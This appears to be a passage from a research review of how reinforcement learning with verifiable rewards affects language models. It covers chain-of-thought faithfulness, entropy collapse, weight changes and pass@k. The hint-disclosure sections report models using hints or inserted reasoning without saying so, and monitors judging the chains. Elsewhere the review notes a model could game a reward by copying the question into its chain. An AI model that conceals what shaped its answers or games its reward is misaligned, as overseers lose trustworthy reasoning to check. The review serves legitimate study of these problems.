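One remedy is a little supervised finetuning before the reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write step-by-step solutions. They finetuned Qwen2.5-3B on the reasoning in these solutions but not on the final answers, and then ran RLVR as before. Approximate scores at the end were:

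| Example solutions | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy leveled off at about 30% without examples and reached roughly 50–63% with the larger sets. Some of that gain may come from o3-mini's methods for solving the tasks rather than from greater reliance on the chain of thought.

The other remedy needs no example solutions. The researchers added either CIR or SR to the ordinary reward for a correct answer. To save computation, they calculated CIR at ten points in the chain instead of at every token. Rewarding one measure generally raised the other, and final accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its SR reward just by copying the question into its chain, so they also tested a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question. The improvement remained. The extra rewards did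 not reliably help with tasks that the model almost never solved, since they give no information about how to solve such tasks.

*Why2Speak* (2026) describes a similar attempt to reward dependence on the chain, which brought no measurable gain in faithfulness over rewarding accuracy alone. The model could raise this reward by depending on the presence of some reasoning text, whatever the text contained. CIR doesn't control for this either. But this explanation is less likely for Yu and colleagues' result, because SR rose together with CIR, and SR depends on what the chain contains.

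### Easy questions and hard ones

Much larger models also write reasoning that they don't need. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), an open OpenAI model. They tried to find out the model's eventual answer at points throughout each chain of reasoning, using three methods: they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity; they cut the chain off and forced an answer; and they asked a separate model, the monitor, whether the text so far had indicated an answer.

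On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test that relies mainly on recall, the probe and the forced answers were often correct from the start, well before the monitor could find an answer in the text. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe gave one option a probability above 90% throughout. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, as expected if the model works out the answer as it writes. The difference between the two tests was larger for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS.

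Much of the text on easy questions was therefore unnecessary. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU, and the model kept 97% of its original accuracy.

Some of the self-checking was genuine, however. Reconsiderations, realizations and backtracking made up about 2% of steps in responses where the probe stayed above 90% throughout, compared with 4.5% in other responses. Models thus reflected more when their internal state was less settled, although the study found that neither changes in the probe nor reflective remarks consistently came first.

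These are finished models, so the results show how their chains work now, not how reinforcement learning changed them. Attempts to isolate that effect have produced conflicting results. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compares 16 models and concludes that reinforcement learning makes answers depend on the written chain. On GSM8K, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 88% on a measure of how much the answer depends on the written steps, against 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the developers trained these models in many different ways, and the paper uses behavior to classify at least one of them, Grok-4, as lacking reinforcement learning, so its argument is partly circular.

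*RFEval* (2026) makes a better-controlled comparison between versions of the same 7-billion-parameter models, MiMo and Olmo 3, that differ in their later training. It concludes that reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful. Such conflicts are hard to resolve because nobody has a direct record of a model's underlying reasoning to check against. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) therefore treats all current measures of faithfulness as proxies.

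### Whether chains disclose what influenced an answer

A chain can contribute to an answer and still leave out something important. To test for this, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user favors option C. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its chain mentions the hint.

Anthropic researchers ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), when the models used a hint, they disclosed it well under 20% of the time. Reinforcement learning on final answers raised disclosure at first, but the rate soon levelled off. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports from the same work that when training made a model exploit a misleading signal more often, the model did not mention the signal any more often in its written reasoning.

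Reasoning models can have low disclosure and still be more faithful than other models. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, though it used only hints that invited the model to flatter the user. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions instead of planting hints. For example, a model may give the same answer to logically opposed questions and argue for it differently each time. This paper also found that reasoning models did better but were not entirely faithful.

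Newer experiments try to influence answers by inserting reasoning into the chain itself. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), this reliably changed the answers, yet the models seldom acknowledged it. Qwen3-235B acknowledged extreme inserted reasoning in only 17.9% of cases. The chain clearly influenced these answers, so a high score for causal importance would not guarantee that a model explains its answers honestly. Information can also appear in the chain but not in the answer that users see, a gap that *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines in open-weight models. Doubts can be left out of the answer in the same way.

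The most detailed evidence on how disclosure changes during RLVR comes from Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju's *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO for 800 steps, and had a monitor model read the reasoning chains and judge whether a hint had influenced each answer. Their score is the share of influenced answers that the monitor classifies correctly, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it classifies correctly. For example, a monitor that is right on 70% of influenced answers and 80% of uninfluenced ones scores 0.56.

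Training only on mathematics raised the score by 0.11 in the first 300 steps, after which it fell by 0.04. Training on instructions with checkable constraints raised it more in the early steps, by 0.17, and a mixture of all the material raised it by 0.15 and then by another 0.09. On some tests, training on science questions made Qwen3-4B's chains of thought less revealing. Better reasoning scores did not reliably come with better disclosure.

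Models disclosed their use of hints less often on harder test questions. This doesn't necessarily contradict Boppana and colleagues, since the two studies measure different things. A model may need its chain of thought more on a hard question and also be more likely to use a hint without mentioning it, because it can't work out the answer by itself.

The early gains probably don't come from a stronger link between chain and answer. Xiong and colleagues found that disclosure rose as the models directed more attention to the prompt, and tended to fall as the answer drew more on the chain. Since the hints are in the prompt, the disclosure score may partly measure how closely the models attend to it. In a separate test on Qwen3-4B, they changed the chain's conclusion and checked whether the answer changed with it. The results mostly agreed with the disclosure score, though the agreement was weaker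 in the smaller model.

Disclosure also tended to rise as the models' responses became less varied. The smaller model's average score reached 0.21 after training only on hard questions, which gave it few correct rollouts to reinforce, and 0.39 after training on easy ones. The researchers suspect that the hard questions gave too little reward for the model to settle on a few consistent ways of reasoning, which would be easier for a monitor to read.

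## How training narrows the range of answers and what changes inside the model

Reinforcement training usually makes a model's responses to a question more alike. A model that solved a problem in several ways before training may write nearly the same solution every time afterwards. Researchers track this with entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens.

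### Entropy in a small example

At each position in a response, the entropy is

H = −(sum over all tokens of p × ln p)

where p is the probability of a token and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that a model answering the prime-number question has written "To find the sum, I will", and that only three words can follow:

| Next word | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| list | 50% | 90% |
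| check | 30% | 7% |
| start | 20% | 3% |
| **Entropy** | 1.03 | 0.39 |

If one token has all the probability, the entropy is 0. Papers usually report the average entropy over all positions in a batch of responses. This average is low from the start, because grammar and arithmetic leave little choice at most positions. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K and measured the share of positions where a single token had a probability of at least 99%. It rose from 63% before training to 86% after 360 steps.

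Entropy collapse is the usual name for a rapid fall in entropy to almost zero. It can stall training, since GRPO gets no training signal from a group of eight near-identical rollouts that all earn the same reward. It may also prevent the model from finding some solutions that it would otherwise have found over many attempts.

### Why rewarding correct answers narrows them

For a single question, the expected binary reward is the total probability of the correct responses. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, point out that if nothing in the objective rewards entropy, putting all the probability on one correct response is an optimal solution. The expected reward is then 1, the maximum. The objective is linear, and a linear function on the set of probability distributions always has a maximum at a corner, where one response has all the probability.

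Their proposition goes too far in stating that every optimal solution has this form. As their own appendix shows, any distribution over correct responses gets the same reward. A model could add the primes in order half the time and in convenient pairs (3 + 17, 7 + 13, 11 + 19) the other half, and it would still get a reward of 1 every time. Because the reward allows the collapse but does not require it, the explanation must also include how training changes the model.

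One cause is that common methods get more reinforcement than rare ones. Suppose a model uses each method with the probabilities below. The mean reward is 0.9, so every correct rollout has an advantage of +0.1 and every wrong one −0.9, without the division by the standard deviation. In the simplest version of the algorithm, each rollout adjusts a score for its own method, and the model converts the scores into probabilities. The total push on a method is its advantage multiplied by how often it appears:

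| Method | Reward | Before | Total push | After one large update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add in order | 1 | 60% | +0.06 | 71% |
| Add in pairs | 1 | 30% | +0.03 | 26% |
| Wrong total | 0 | 10% | −0.09 | 3% |

Adding in pairs becomes less common even though it was right every time. *PEAR* (2025) attributes a general form of this result to Cui and colleagues, who found that updates systematically reduce entropy when they reinforce tokens with both a high probability and a high advantage.

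The strength of the effect depends on the update rule. Park and colleagues also analyze an idealized rule, the natural policy gradient, which multiplies each option's probability by a factor that depends only on its advantage. The probabilities of both correct methods would then grow by the same factor, so their ratio would stay at two to one. Real training matches neither version exactly, because all questions share the same parameters.

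Chance adds to the imbalance. A method the model uses 5% of the time is missing from a group of eight rollouts about 66% of the time. When that happens, only the more common methods get credit, which makes the rare method less likely to appear in the next group.

### How clipping adds to the collapse

GRPO's clipping also affects entropy. The upper limit lowers entropy because it restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones, which mostly holds back alternatives to the model's first choice. The lower limit raises entropy because it stops training from reducing a token's probability much further once it has fallen by 20%. Park and colleagues prove both effects for a simplified model in which one token dominates at each position.

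To separate the effect of clipping from that of learning, researchers trained models with random rewards, which gave the models nothing to learn. Their theory predicts that entropy would not change in this setup without clipping. With the usual clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2, entropy still fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. It stayed roughly constant in a model with untrained weights, whose probabilities were almost even.

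They then made copies of Qwen2.5-3B partway through training with real rewards and gave each copy the same next update, changing only the clipping. The upper limit lowered entropy and the lower limit raised it, whether or not the other limit was active. This is strong evidence that clipping itself has these effects. However, with real rewards, entropy fell even when the researchers removed the upper limit, so clipping is not the only cause of the decline.

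### What developers do about it

The simplest remedy is to loosen the upper limit, as the ByteDance and Tsinghua team did when they raised it to 1.28. Park and colleagues tried removing each limit in turn on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These are averages over four mathematics tests and three runs:

| Clipping | Average accuracy | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits | 38.0% | 53.5% |
| No upper limit | 38.2% | 58.5% |
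| No lower limit | 35.6% | 50.2% |

Removing the upper limit left average accuracy about the same but made it more likely that at least one of 32 answers was correct (pass@32). The gain was largest on the 2024 AIME, where pass@32 rose from 26.3% to 38.2%. On MATH500, the average fell slightly and the runs varied widely, so removing the limit may make training less stable.

Other remedies act on entropy more directly. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares several, including an adaptive bonus to keep entropy above a chosen level. Two others, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, select tokens with high covariance between log-probability and advantage. The covariance is high when a likely token appears in a good rollout or an unlikely token appears in a bad one, and updates in both cases concentrate the probabilities. Clip-Cov leaves a small number of these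 tokens out of the update. KL-Cov adds a penalty when their probabilities move away from those of the model that generated the rollouts. This penalty applies to only 0.02% of tokens in the settings listed in *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026).

Keeping entropy high does not guarantee a better model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that some studies attribute poor results to low entropy, while others report better performance from deliberately reducing it. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the models trained with it still scored 61% and 71% on MATH500.

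A 7-billion-parameter run with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Its responses had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share that gave an answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1%. Because almost every rollout failed, most updates contained no reward signal that could help the model recover.

The practitioner's guide *What Broke &amp; Why* describes similar experiences. In one run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed up but accuracy fluctuated, while in other runs low entropy was a sign of useful sharpening. The guide recommends reading entropy alongside results on held-out questions. That seems right, since a model can lose variety by dropping either its mistakes or alternative correct methods, and average entropy does not distinguish the two.

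### A few tokens account for most of the gain

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training changes a model's responses throughout or only at certain points. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two trained versions, one using DAPO, the ByteDance and Tsinghua team's version of GRPO, and the other using the more conservative *SimpleRL-Zoo* recipe. They gave the base and trained models the same text, taken from the trained model's solutions to the 2024 AIME, and compared their next-token probabilities at every position.

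The probabilities were almost identical at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. The differences were largest on average near the start of a response, where the approach is set. Supervised finetuning of the same base model changed far more positions, so not all further training produces such sparse changes.

The researchers then tested whether the few differences mattered. They let the base model write a solution, but wherever the two models' probabilities differed by more than a threshold, they took the next token from the trained model. They also did the reverse, inserting the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions. The results on the 2024 AIME were:

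| Model writing most of the text | Source of inserted tokens | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy without insertions | Accuracy with insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Changing a small share of the tokens was enough to produce or remove the whole gain. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of insertions allowed, so the gain did not depend on a single word. Many replacements looked interchangeable to a human reader but led to different solutions.

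This result follows partly from the design, because if the trained model chooses the token wherever the two models clearly disagree, the combined text has to resemble the trained model's. The small number of insertions needed is more informative. But the base model could not have found where to make them by itself, since that required comparing its probabilities with the trained model's at every step.

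Most of the changes reordered tokens that were already likely under the base model. At positions where the probabilities differed substantially, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's most likely tokens at these positions had a probability below 1% in the base model. Meng and colleagues caution that these rare cases may still matter, since the stronger model had more of them.

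### Where the weights change

A model's weights are the parameters that multiply its internal signals. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the stored weights of released models before and after training. Reinforcement learning left 36–92% of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6–18.8% for supervised finetuning. In the fairest comparison, between two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base with similar mathematics scores, reinforcement learning left 68.3% unchanged and supervised finetuning left 18.8%.

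Rounding partly explains why these weights appear unchanged. The models store their weights in bfloat16, which has only two or three significant digits. Near 1, neighboring values are about 0.008 apart, so a weight of 1 has to increase by about 0.004 before its stored value changes. When the researchers raised the learning rate, which makes each update larger, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. A weight whose stored value is unchanged may therefore have received many small updates.

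Five reinforcement runs from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model used different data and algorithms, yet their visible changes tended to be in the same weights. In the layer the paper reports in detail, the overlap between two runs was 55–60%, compared with 37–47% expected by chance. The changes also tended to fall outside the principal weights, which contribute most to the strongest patterns in each weight matrix. Supervised finetuning disturbed those patterns much more than reinforcement finetuning did.

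To test whether the original model's structure guides the changes made in training, the researchers rearranged the weights in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without altering what the model computed. In those layers, the overlap between the locations of the updates and those in an ordinary run fell to chance, while in the other layers it stayed high. This is good evidence that the pretrained weights, and not just the reward, determine where the updates go.

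They also tried freezing some weights during training. When they updated only small or non-principal weights, about 70% of the total, a 1.5-billion-parameter model followed nearly the same course as in full training and reached comparable accuracy. Updating only the principal weights worked worst.

### Adding a vector instead of retraining

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning without changing any of the original weights. They trained a steering vector for each layer, a list of numbers that the software adds to the layer's output at every token, whatever the question. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B this comes to about 100,000 trained numbers, in a model with more than 7 billion parameters. The average scores on six mathematics tests were:

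| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, temperature 1 | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Original model, always taking the likeliest token | 24.8% | 21.5% |
| Steering vectors, temperature 1 | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| Full training, temperature 1 | 43.8% | 26.4% |

The vectors reproduced nearly all of the gain from full training. Each vector is the same for every question, so it cannot contain a method for solving any particular one and must work by changing how the model uses computations it can already perform. Of the studies here, this one gives the clearest evidence that a large gain in mathematics can come from such existing computations, though only for two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

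The second row of the table shows that, without any training, always taking the most likely token gave Llama about two-thirds of the gain from full training and Qwen a little over one-third. Part of what reinforcement learning adds at temperature 1 may therefore come from lower entropy, which makes a model less likely to sample tokens other than the most likely one.

Part of the remaining gain came from how responses began. A single vector in Qwen's last layer raised its average score to 29.4%, mainly by making responses more likely to start with "To". When Sinii and colleagues put "To" at the start of the original model's responses, accuracy rose by 10–11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's effect. For Llama the corresponding word was "Step", and the effect was smaller. Vectors in earlier layers worked better than the last-layer one in most cases, and the researchers could not explain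 those gains by the opening word alone.

The vectors also transferred between related models, but unevenly. Vectors trained on the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model improved its instruction-tuned version 94% as much as that version's own vectors did, but vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B worsened the performance of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

### Keeping one direction of the update

Even when reinforcement learning changes many weights, a simpler change may be enough to improve reasoning. The difference between a weight matrix before and after training is also a matrix, and any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-1 matrices, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, tested what happens if training keeps only the largest of these pieces.

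Every ten steps, they calculated the total change in each weight matrix since the start of training, kept only its largest rank-1 component, added that to the original weights and continued training from there. They did this for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K. Training reward was clearly lower than with ordinary GRPO, but accuracy on new questions was only slightly lower.

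Ye and colleagues conclude that ordinary training may partly overfit, raising the reward on the training questions in ways that do not carry over to new ones. Memorizing answers could cause this, but the experiment does not identify the cause. It also covers only two models, each on one task.

The result also does not mean that the whole update was small or simple. The largest piece made up so little of the change that the researchers had to scale it up to the size of the full update before it had much effect. Keeping only this enlarged piece also hurt performance outside mathematics. For a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with DAPO, it lowered the score on an instruction-following test from 53.4% to 46.7% and on a safety test from 86.6% to 82.2%.

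Ye and colleagues infer that the smaller pieces of the update preserve a model's general abilities, but the enlarged piece could also be damaging abilities the original model already had. The safety test scores fit either explanation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 78.3% without this training, while a related model, Qwen2.5-7B-R1, scored 77.4% with its full update and 73.2% with only the enlarged piece.

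### How much a small change can mean

The number of changed weights is a poor measure of how much a model has learned. The two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base had similar mathematics scores, although supervised finetuning changed far more of the stored weights. Weights also act in combination, so small changes to many of them can alter the course of a long calculation.

Counting tokens has a similar problem. If a solution depends on 38 choices and the base model makes each one correctly half the time, the chance of making all 38 correctly is 1 in 2³⁸, or about 1 in 275 billion. The odds are better on real problems because many routes can lead to the right answer, and Qwen2.5-32B solved about 8% of the AIME questions before training. Still, a model can assign a reasonable probability to every token in a solution and almost never write the whole solution. To tell whether the base model could already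 produce the solution, researchers have to sample complete answers, often hundreds per question.

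## Whether training adds abilities or selects among existing ones

Reinforcement training raises the chance that a model's first answer is right. It is less clear whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model can't, or only finds the same solutions more often. To test this, researchers sample hundreds of answers per problem from both models and count the problems that each one solves at least once.

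### Pass@k with two problems

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark score is the model's chance of solving each problem, averaged over all the problems. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the base model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 80% of the time and never solves the second.

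| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.155 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

With one attempt, the trained model scores more than twice as high as the base model. With 256 attempts, the base model has a 92% chance of solving the second problem as well, and its average reaches 0.96, while the trained model's average stays at 0.50 regardless of the number of attempts.

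In a real test p is unknown, so researchers draw n responses, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k responses picked from those n include a correct one:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct responses out of 8 and k = 2, the estimate is 1 − 15/28 ≈ 0.46.

A model can have a count of zero even when p is above zero. The base model in the example would fail all 256 attempts at the second problem about 8% of the time. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that after 256 straight failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is still about 1.2%.

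### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started the current debate by comparing many trained models with the models they came from. The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. They drew up to 1,024 responses per problem on six tests, from GSM8K to the 2024 AIME. Other experiments tested models on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures.

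The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate mathematics and physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

The trained models solved almost no problems that their starting models had not also solved. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not.

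Yue and colleagues also followed a single GRPO run. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
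| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps, during which pass@256 fell by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3 points but lowered pass@256 by more than 4. So in this run, the narrowing came mainly from continuing to train after most of the gain had been made. Lower entropy explains only part of the narrowing. When the researchers raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, it still scored below the base model at large k.

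Their strongest claim is that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. The evidence for this is perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p over the tokens)

For two AIME problems, the trained model's responses had about the same perplexity under the base model as the most predictable of the base model's own responses. This is weak evidence that training selects among existing abilities, because a few very unlikely tokens barely change the perplexity of a long response. Suppose that every token in a 500-token solution has a probability of 90%, which gives a perplexity of 1.11. If three crucial tokens instead have a probability of 1%, the perplexity rises only to 1.14, but the solution becomes about 700,000 times less likely.

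Finetuning on another model's solutions did extend the range of problems a model could solve. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is Qwen2.5-Math-7B finetuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and its pass@k was well above the base model's at every k tested. The same base model trained with reinforcement learning showed no such advantage. But DeepSeek-R1 is a far larger model that itself learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning. The comparison shows that a small model benefits from outside examples, but not how the large one acquired its methods.

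### Similar gains without training

If training mostly makes existing solutions more frequent, a better way of sampling from the base model should bring some of the same gain. Karan and Du tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025). Their method raises the base model's probability for each whole response to a power and samples in proportion to the result. If three responses have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, using the fourth power means they are sampled about 61%, 19% and 19% of the time.

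Lowering the temperature also favors likely text, but one token at a time, so it can pick a likely word whose continuations are all unlikely. There are too many possible responses to list, so the method approximates the new probabilities by repeatedly rewriting part of a response and using the base model's probabilities to decide whether to keep each change.

On tests of mathematics, programming and science, single-attempt accuracy came close to GRPO's and sometimes exceeded it, without a verifier or any change to the weights. However, each answer required much more computation.

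This fits with the finding by Sinii and colleagues that always choosing the most likely token achieved part of the gain that training produces. Selection can evidently account for a lot of that gain. Reinforcement learning may still do more than select, since two methods can reach similar averages by solving different problems. Also, a method that favors likely responses won't help where the correct one is unlikely.

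### Lucky guesses

Results at large values of k can also mislead, because more attempts give a model more chances to reach the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one. Language models don't guess evenly, but with enough attempts a base model will sometimes reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

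Wen, Liu and colleagues make this objection in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, modifies pass@k by counting a response as correct only if its reasoning is valid and its final answer is right. If 20 of 1,024 responses reach the right answer and 5 of those also have valid reasoning, then c, the number of responses counted as correct, is 5 instead of 20.

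There were too many chains to check by hand, so Wen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek judge each one several times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the DAPO model trained from it. The base model caught up on plain pass@k, as before, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for the 2024 and 2025 AIME, up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was wider on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data was collected. There was little difference on two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC23, and no improvement on Minerva.

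The strength of this evidence depends on how reliable the judge is. Wen and colleagues inspected some of the chains it rejected and agreed that the errors were serious. They also acknowledge that scores may have risen because the model learned to write chains that this judge accepts. Yue and colleagues had already worried about guessing and read solutions themselves. Among AIME problems that the 7-billion-parameter base model solved less than 5% of the time, they found at least one valid solution for five out of six. Their sample is much smaller, but a human judged it. The two findings are compatible if base models often guess but occasionally reason correctly.

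Programming avoids the problem of lucky guesses, because a program rarely passes every test by chance. Wen and colleagues found gains in programming with plain pass@k. AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which started from DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, stayed ahead of it on most of the six versions of LiveCodeBench they tested. With another trained model, the advantage at large k came only from medium and hard problems. These results conflict with the crossover that Yue and colleagues saw in programming. The two teams tested different trained models, so the most likely explanation is that some training recipes extend the range of problems a model can solve and others shrink it.

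### What "new ability" means

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a new ability. An ability may be new because the base model never produces a correct solution. It may instead be rarely sampled, meaning the base model shows it once in a few hundred attempts and the trained model shows it most of the time. Or it may be a new combination of steps that the base model can do separately but almost never completes in sequence.

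There is a general argument that reinforcement learning cannot create abilities of the first kind. For a given question, a model's support is the set of responses to which it gives a probability above zero. RLVR reinforces only what the model writes. A correct response outside the support never appears in a rollout, so it never earns a reward, and the model cannot learn it. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) makes a practical version of this argument, that reinforcement learning cannot adequately solve problems beyond what a model can reach by exploring.

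Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, derive a formula that shows how the argument works for a single token. Before turning its scores into probabilities, the model gives each possible token v a score. The expected change in that score is

η × π(v) × [(1 − π(v)) × A(v) − (sum over all other tokens u of π(u) × A(u))]

where η is the learning rate, π is a token's probability and A its advantage. If advantages are measured from the average reward, their probability-weighted sum is zero, and the formula shrinks to η × π(v) × A(v). A token with a probability near zero therefore hardly moves, however good it is.

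The argument needs three assumptions, and real training breaks all of them to some extent.

The argument's first assumption is that some responses have a probability of exactly zero. The function that converts scores into probabilities never returns zero, so every text has some chance of being produced and the argument excludes nothing. A more realistic assumption is that some responses are too unlikely to turn up during training, which depends on the number of rollouts. A solution with a probability of 0.1% appears in a group of eight rollouts about 0.8% of the time. Over twenty passes through the data, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 15%, even if its probability never rises.

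The argument also treats each question separately. But the model uses the same parameters for every question, so learning to solve one can make a solution to another more likely before the model has ever produced that solution.

Finally, all the training text has to come from the model itself, which is no longer true once developers add solutions from a teacher.

### Longer training

Developers can also give rare solutions more time to appear. According to Yao and colleagues, *ProRL* (2025) argues that many experiments stop after a few hundred steps, before the model has had a chance to explore. ProRL extends its runs by periodically resetting the reference model and the optimizer, and reports reasoning that the model lacked at the start. Wen and colleagues note that ProRL also acknowledges some loss in pass@k.

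Yao and colleagues suggest that both sides of the debate are right about different stages of training. Suppose a model can begin a solution in three ways, which lead to the right answer with different frequency. The push on each one is again its probability multiplied by its advantage:

| Opening | Chance of success | Early probability | Early push | Late probability | Late push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
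| Familiar | 60% | 69% | +0.122 | 99% | −0.003 |
| Rare | 90% | 1% | +0.005 | 1% | +0.003 |
| Useless | 0% | 30% | −0.127 | 0% | 0 |

At first, nearly all the reinforcement goes to the familiar opening, because it is common and better than the useless one. Once the useless opening has disappeared, the average reward is about 0.6, slightly above what the familiar opening earns, so the rare opening begins to replace it. Developers who stop training early see only the narrowing toward the familiar opening, not the rare one's later gains.

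The second stage depends on the rare option being better. In the toy example that Yao and colleagues simulate, the rare option earns a larger reward, but a binary reward gives every correct response the same 1. If both openings always led to the right answer, the rare one would never catch up. The rare option also has to survive the first stage, and an option sampled 1% of the time is missing from 92% of groups of eight responses.

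Yao and colleagues tried to preserve rare options by updating only on rollouts with a negative advantage, which lowers the probability of failed outputs and spreads the freed probability over everything else. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH. On the 2025 AIME, pass@256 was 46.7% for both the base model and ordinary GRPO, and 66.7% with negative updates only, a difference of six problems out of 30. On MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test outside the training material, ordinary GRPO lowered pass@256 from 100% to 90.6%, while the negative-only version kept it at 100%. These results are good evidence for the remedy but weaker evidence for the second stage, since ordinary GRPO's entropy fell quickly and the recovery appeared with other update rules.

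More training does not by itself add abilities. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same MATH problems for 20 epochs. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They explain the drop by asking which problems still have room to improve. If one rollout in eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is already 1 − (7/8)^256, or practically 1. Further training on that problem can raise its pass@1 but not its pass@256. Most updates in a normal run go to such problems, where they mainly concentrate the model's output on the solutions it already produces most often.

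Chen and colleagues tested this by updating only on problems that the model had failed in all eight rollouts. GRPO provides no learning signal on such problems, so they used a simpler rule that assigns −1 to each wrong answer and lowers its probability. On difficult tests, pass@256 ended higher than the base model's. Updating only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256, and by more as the number of successes increased.

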